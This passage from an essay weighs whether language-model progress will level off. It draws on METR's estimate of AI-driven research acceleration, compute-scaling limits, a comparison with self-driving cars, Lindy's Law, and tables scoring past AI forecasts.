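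METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's team had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 80% figure is explicitly a guess. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

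Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run, and a company whose researchers work faster has a good reason to buy more of it. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the pace. If research compute also doubled, doubling the labour would be enough. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's attribution is right only if Anthropic would have kept most of the speed-up without the extra experiments, and the public data aren't enough to tell whether it would have.

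Even if METR is right about the cause, a faster pace need not lead to runaway progress. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the key question is whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate with compute held fixed. Suppose each generation of models takes twice as much research effort as the last, because the easy ideas are found first. The table shows how many months each generation then takes, depending on how much the previous one multiplies research effort.

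| Effort multiplies by | First generation | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 | 20 | 33 | 56 | 93 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Naam is right if AI adds effort more slowly than the problems get harder, as in the first row. In the last row, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. METR's finding is compatible with all three rows, because it covers a single speed-up at a company whose other inputs were also growing. Davidson takes it as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence for an explosion after that. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

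Language models can avoid a plateau without anything so dramatic. Doubling the pace of efficiency research would be about enough to offset the slower growth in compute calculated above. But the faster pace would have to last even after experiments run short of compute, and experiments count for almost as much as labour in Greenblatt's formula.

### The AI100 panel's view of scaling

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In November 2026, its 12-member panel concluded that scaling had driven the main advances since 2021 but was running into limits on data and compute. According to Constantin, the panel reasoned that new, high-quality data is running short and that compute for leading models costs too much. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to matter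 more from now on.

The panel's claim about data is well supported, since even the latest projected date is only six years away. Its claim about compute is premature. The growth trend can't last until 2030 on any likely budget, but the four largest spenders raised their investment by about 80% in 2026, and one existing data centre could supply more than ten times the compute used to train Grok 4. OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell faster in 2026 than in the years before.

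The panel's remark that "AI is not yet paying its way" may matter more than either limit, because investors could stop paying for growth well before developers run out of chips or text. Yet the panel did not forecast a plateau. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel expects the next five years, at the current pace, to be as surprising as the last five. Some of that progress would have to come from longer reasoning, which needs the same chips and electricity as training.

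## Whether the driving record predicts language models

Shortages of money, chips and text could slow the progress of language models regardless of what happened with self-driving cars. The argument from driving gives a separate reason to expect a plateau. Its first two premises are that driving networks levelled off too early and that a general property of neural networks caused this.

### Whether driving levelled off, and why

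Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same city streets, and neither Waymo's nor Cruise's scaling study found a point where more data stopped helping. Bouchard responds to such evidence by noting that safety is only one part of driving well, since a parked car is perfectly safe. The cars stay inside mapped areas and request human help. Bouchard argues that if they could drive wherever people do, replacing human drivers might be the largest business opportunity in history, and companies would be taking it.

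Bouchard is right that the cars can't yet do the whole job. But Waymo's public service has expanded slowly rather than leveling off, from one city in 2020 to 14 in 2026. The record shows that a network can perform flawlessly in a demonstration and still need a decade of work before anyone can rely on it. If language models follow the same course, they will become dependable long after their first impressive results, but they won't necessarily level off permanently below human ability.

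The cause of the delay is harder to settle. Neural networks get diminishing returns from data and struggle with unfamiliar situations, but hand-written code, small onboard computers, regulation, cost and a very high safety threshold also delayed the cars. Someone who blames the networks can reply that their two weaknesses caused most of the delay. Drago Anguelov, a Waymo vice president, gave this view some support in a 2021 talk. He called making machine learning robust where it has almost no examples an open research problem, and said that adding expert knowledge helps. Waymo then built a working taxi service by combining machine learning with expert knowledge, so engineers could work around the weakness, at least within a limited area.

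### What the two cases share

Driving networks and language models both begin by imitating people, which gives them plenty of practice at ordinary situations but very little at rare ones.

Rare situations come up often at large scale. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, said in 2025 that Waymo's fleet experienced every week or every month what a driver might experience once in a lifetime. An American drives roughly 800,000 miles in a lifetime, and by mid-2026 the fleet covered that distance about every day and a half. Chatbots face the same problem. If each of 100 million users made one truly odd request of a chatbot in an 80-year life, the chatbot would get about 3,400 such requests a day.

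Early successes misled observers in both fields. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, Newman recalls that people once assumed a computer would have to master thinking to play chess. GPT-4 later did well on a school biology exam that had seemed to require substantial reasoning, apparently by combining shallow reasoning with an enormous store of knowledge. Newman compares such results to a tennis player winning all four major tournaments, which is no reason to expect the same player to win the Tour de France. The tasks models had mastered by 2023 required no knowledge of a particular workplace, and a qualified person could do each one in a few minutes without revising anything.

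That limit has since moved a long way. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 matched human professionals on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Newman's warning still applies to work that depends on months of context, but models now have a much wider set of abilities than he described.

Mistakes can also do serious harm in both fields. Karpathy extended his "march of nines" from cars to software that companies run for their customers, where one error could expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He didn't extend it to casual programming, where a failure does little harm.

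### Where they differ

Most of the differences favour language models, but each of them disappears in some uses.

| | Self-driving car | Language model | Uses in which the model loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | A fraction of a second, on a small computer | Minutes or hours, in a data centre | Live interpreting, controlling machinery |
| Second attempts | Can't undo a collision | Can discard a draft and start again | Sending payments, deleting files |
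| Supervision | Takes as long as driving | Often takes less time than the work itself | Agents that run overnight, work that no reviewer understands |
| Practice | Real crashes are rare and harmful | Software can check millions of proofs and programs | Choosing a research direction, managing people |
| Value while imperfect | Little, until nobody has to watch the road | A draft that is often wrong can still save time | Unsupervised medical or financial decisions |

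Supervision may matter most. Suppose a task takes a person *T* minutes, checking a model's attempt takes *c* minutes, and the model succeeds with probability *p*. A person who checks first and redoes the failures spends, on average,

c + (1 − p)T

This is less than *T* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. If the task takes an hour and checking takes ten minutes, the model saves time as long as it succeeds more than 17% of the time. A driver supervising a car has to watch the road for the whole journey, so *c* equals *T*, and the car saves no time at any success rate. Language models could therefore earn money while still quite unreliable, whereas robotaxi companies had to make their cars very reliable before they could remove the driver.

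The formula assumes that the person catches every mistake. It also gives a language model no advantage over a car when checking means repeating the work, as when a doctor has to examine the patient again to confirm a diagnosis. If nobody checks, how reliable the model must be depends on how much its mistakes cost. A model that saves $50 on each financial decision, but occasionally makes a mistake that costs $50,000, is worth using only if it makes fewer than one extra mistake per 1,000 decisions. For uses like this, the driving record is a good guide, and people should expect a long wait between a convincing demonstration and a safe product.

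Driving is a single job with a few controls, while AGI would have to handle every kind of intellectual work, so Bouchard concludes that systems that struggle with driving have even less chance in science. Mathematics is already a counterexample. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. No car could yet drive everywhere in any weather. What people find easy is evidently a poor guide to what networks find easy, though answers in mathematics can be checked exactly, unlike those in journalism and philosophy, which Bouchard also mentions.

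### Choosing the comparison

Go and protein structure prediction suggest the opposite forecast from driving. In Go, self-play took a network far past human players within days. Biologists had worked for decades on predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes in the field's main contest about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.

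Bouchard's examples are failed predictions about driving, radiology and computer code, so they are better evidence about forecasters than about neural networks. A fairer method is to choose the fields first and then look up what happened in each.

| Field | Networks matched skilled people or the best older method | Networks took over the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | On mapped city streets | No |
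| English speech recognition | On many kinds of recording | Partly |
| Translation | On many texts | No |
| Breast screening | Yes, working with radiologists | No |
| Go | Yes | No such job |
| Weather forecasting | Yes | No |
| Protein structure | For most single proteins | No |

In all seven fields, networks reached a high standard on at least part of the central task, so none supports a forecast that networks usually stall far below human level on a well-defined task. But networks rarely took over an occupation, because jobs include other duties and institutions change slowly. On this evidence, language models should match people at many separate tasks well before they replace people in the jobs that include those tasks.

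The table probably makes neural networks look more successful than they are. It covers fields that attracted large research efforts and have good tests, and networks that never worked well would have attracted neither. Nobody in these fields was trying to build a general intelligence either, so their records provide little direct evidence about AGI. A better approach is to compare each use of a language model with the field it most resembles. Mathematics is more like Go, since software can check every step, while an agent that moves money unsupervised is more like driving.

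### Plateaus that don't depend on cars

The most detailed sceptical forecast, Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025), does not use self-driving cars as evidence. Ruthenis expected pretraining to keep improving models, but to do less and less for their general intelligence. In his view, a model is good at a scattered set of problems whose solutions resemble its training data, and at problems very similar to those. It may therefore do one task brilliantly and fail at a similar one that anyone able to do the first could manage.

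He thought reinforcement learning would make models reliable tools for fixed kinds of work but wouldn't carry over to work that is hard to verify. He expected AGI to come from some other approach, perhaps in 5 to 15 years, and gave language models about a 20% chance of reaching it. He also said in advance that if models solved mathematics, which he didn't expect, that might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

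The results since then are mixed. Hundreds of solved open problems come close to his exception, although "solving mathematics" has no agreed meaning. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in about a year, which also counts against him because people have to judge the index's projects. METR's latest tests support him, since models still did badly at work that required judgement.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds a narrower view. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he distinguishes people who think language models are built wrongly for the most important tasks from those who think the world will run out of data or computing power first. He belongs mainly to the first group, but outsiders can't check his reasons because he keeps them private. He fears that publishing them could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

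In the comments on his 2023 post, Byrnes wrote that he had come to think reinforcement learning was necessary for dangerous levels of ability, and that it was much more central to the brain than to the chatbots of the time. Developers have since given it a far larger role, so the systems people now call language models differ from the ones he first doubted. In his 2026 update, he stands by the post except for the word "plateau". He also warns people who share his view not to feel safe for long, because 10 or 20 years is enough time for somebody to invent and scale up a new technique.

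### Whether a new method would arrive in time

Bouchard expects a new kind of AI eventually, but thinks it extremely unlikely to go from discovery to AGI within seven years. One reply to the post points out that in 2018 almost nobody had heard of the approach that led to ChatGPT, and that seven years later systems built on it were passing doctoral exams. Bouchard answers that those seven years did not produce AGI either. The precedent shows how quickly a new method can spread and improve, but not whether the next one would reach AGI.

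In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated how long the next major advance would take. The transformer was nine years old, so he guessed that an equally important advance was about nine years away, with a 25% chance of arriving within three. He gave a 25% chance that an advance as large as modern deep learning would arrive within five years. He also argued that a new method would probably continue the old trend from wherever language models stopped, because companies keep many untested ideas, would try them as soon as scaling failed, and already own the hardware to train the successful one at full size.

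OpenAI's recent history fits this account, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning kept its models improving while its pretraining loss was flat. This is encouraging, but one case can't establish a rule, particularly since these methods built on the same pretrained networks instead of replacing them.

### Trying to time the bend

No process can grow exponentially forever, so everyone in this debate accepts that growth must eventually slow. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Alexander argued that this is almost no help in predicting when. He collected forecasts that had predicted a slowdown too early. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would stop. His worst example was Ge and colleagues' S-curve for METR's data, because later models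 soon exceeded its predictions.

Alexander's collection is one-sided because it includes only forecasts that growth would level off sooner than it did. A list of forecasts that growth would last longer than it did could start with the robotaxi promises of 2015 to 2019. Alexander does include one real plateau, in aircraft speed. Aircraft got faster through several generations of engine, each with its own limit, until nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for the next. The official airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976.

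For trends that nobody understands, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb under which a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is *t* years old, the version he uses gives

chance of ending within x years = x / (t + x)

He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old and gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it ends within two years. This estimate depends heavily on the starting date.

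| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, when the Epoch index began to rise faster | 2 years | 50% | 17% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 62% |

Alexander tells readers to count from the last time the trend changed, which arguably means counting from 2024. The change in 2024 was a speed-up, so a trend can end without slowing down.

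Lindy's Law is also meant only for cases of near-total ignorance, as Alexander says, and forecasters know quite a lot about the inputs to AI. With his starting date, the formula gives a 36% chance that the trend ends within four years. Given the budgets in the previous section, growth in training compute is much more likely than that to slow by 2030, although better methods could keep ability rising. Alexander's demand is still reasonable. Anyone who expects progress to stop below a particular level should either explain, with numbers, what will stop it or say why the default guess is wrong in this case. People who expect the trend to continue should give the same explanation when they forecast further ahead than the known inputs allow.

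### How the dated predictions have done

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI researchers also expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something in six months, readers would have done well to expect it in six to 18 months.

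Most forecasters expected models to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but models did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast was also too slow, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027.

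A large forecasting tournament held in 2022 had a similar result. Forecasting Research's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 settled questions from the tournament and finds that participants underestimated AI progress on several benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated it most.

Optimists have also made wrong predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracker of prominent predictions, had graded five by August and marked four of them wrong. Those four included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Hinton has admitted that his predictions about jobs were wrong, according to Bolt's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026).

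In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the same events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 if nothing else slowed them.

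The sceptics' forecasts need the same scrutiny. In October 2024, Fortune (2024) published an article describing language models as "nearing the top of the S-curve". A month later, in *CONFIRMED*, Marcus quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's complaint that adding processors was no longer increasing intelligence.

| Date | Prediction | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton: networks will outperform radiologists within five or ten years, so stop training them | Record numbers of US training places in 2025 | Too fast |
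| October 2024 | Fortune: language models are near their peak | The Epoch index rose by about 15 points a year through 2025 | Too slow |
| November 2024 | Marcus: scaling has reached diminishing returns | OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat for another year, then fell sharply; ability kept rising | Partly right |
| December 2024 | AI researchers' median: AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026 | Too slow |
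| March 2025 | Ruthenis: models will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40% then, 94% by September 2026 | Too fast |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Missed for code in general | Too fast |
| April 2025 | Lifland and Kokotajlo: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| August 2025 | Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September | Too slow |
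| October 2025 | Bouchard: no rapid improvement at agentic tasks | The best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% | Too slow |

Marcus's record includes correct predictions as well as misses. In early 2025 he conceded that his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* hadn't anticipated how well OpenAI's research tool Deep Research would work. But he had expected several companies to reach the same level and compete on price, and by then they had.

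Ruthenis's mistake is odd for a sceptic, because he was too optimistic about FrontierMath. He thought the benchmark was easier than it turned out to be, and that beating it would mean less.

Forecasts of test scores, mathematics and revenue were mostly too slow, while forecasts that AI would soon replace people were mostly too fast. Newman warned in 2023 that estimates based on current abilities would always tend to be optimistic. He was right about jobs but has so far been wrong about most things that researchers can score. The driving forecasts belong with those about jobs, because the promised car would replace the driver.

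Todd's review covers a short period, and many of its results depend on the same trend. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. The faster trend continued, so many of his forecasts missed in the same direction. The forecasters also did well on one very important question. Most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

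### Why a later plateau is still possible

Suppose that in early 2025 someone thought three outcomes equally likely: language models had already levelled off, they would level off around 2030, or they would overtake people before levelling off. Progress since then rules out the first and fits the other two about equally well, so the probability of each rises from a third to a half. This person should now consider a plateau around 2030 more likely, even though everyone who said in 2025 that models had levelled off was wrong.

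Todd's original forecast also had a time limit, so a slowdown in 2029 would not contradict it. He argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for running agents would all keep working through 2028, and they have so far.

Faster progress would make models more capable by the time a plateau came. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 129 days until the end of 2030, models would handle tasks about 2,600 times as long as today's. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would be about 120 times as long. But models succeed only half the time on tasks at these horizons, so even the higher figure would not establish that anyone could trust a model to make medical or financial decisions unsupervised.
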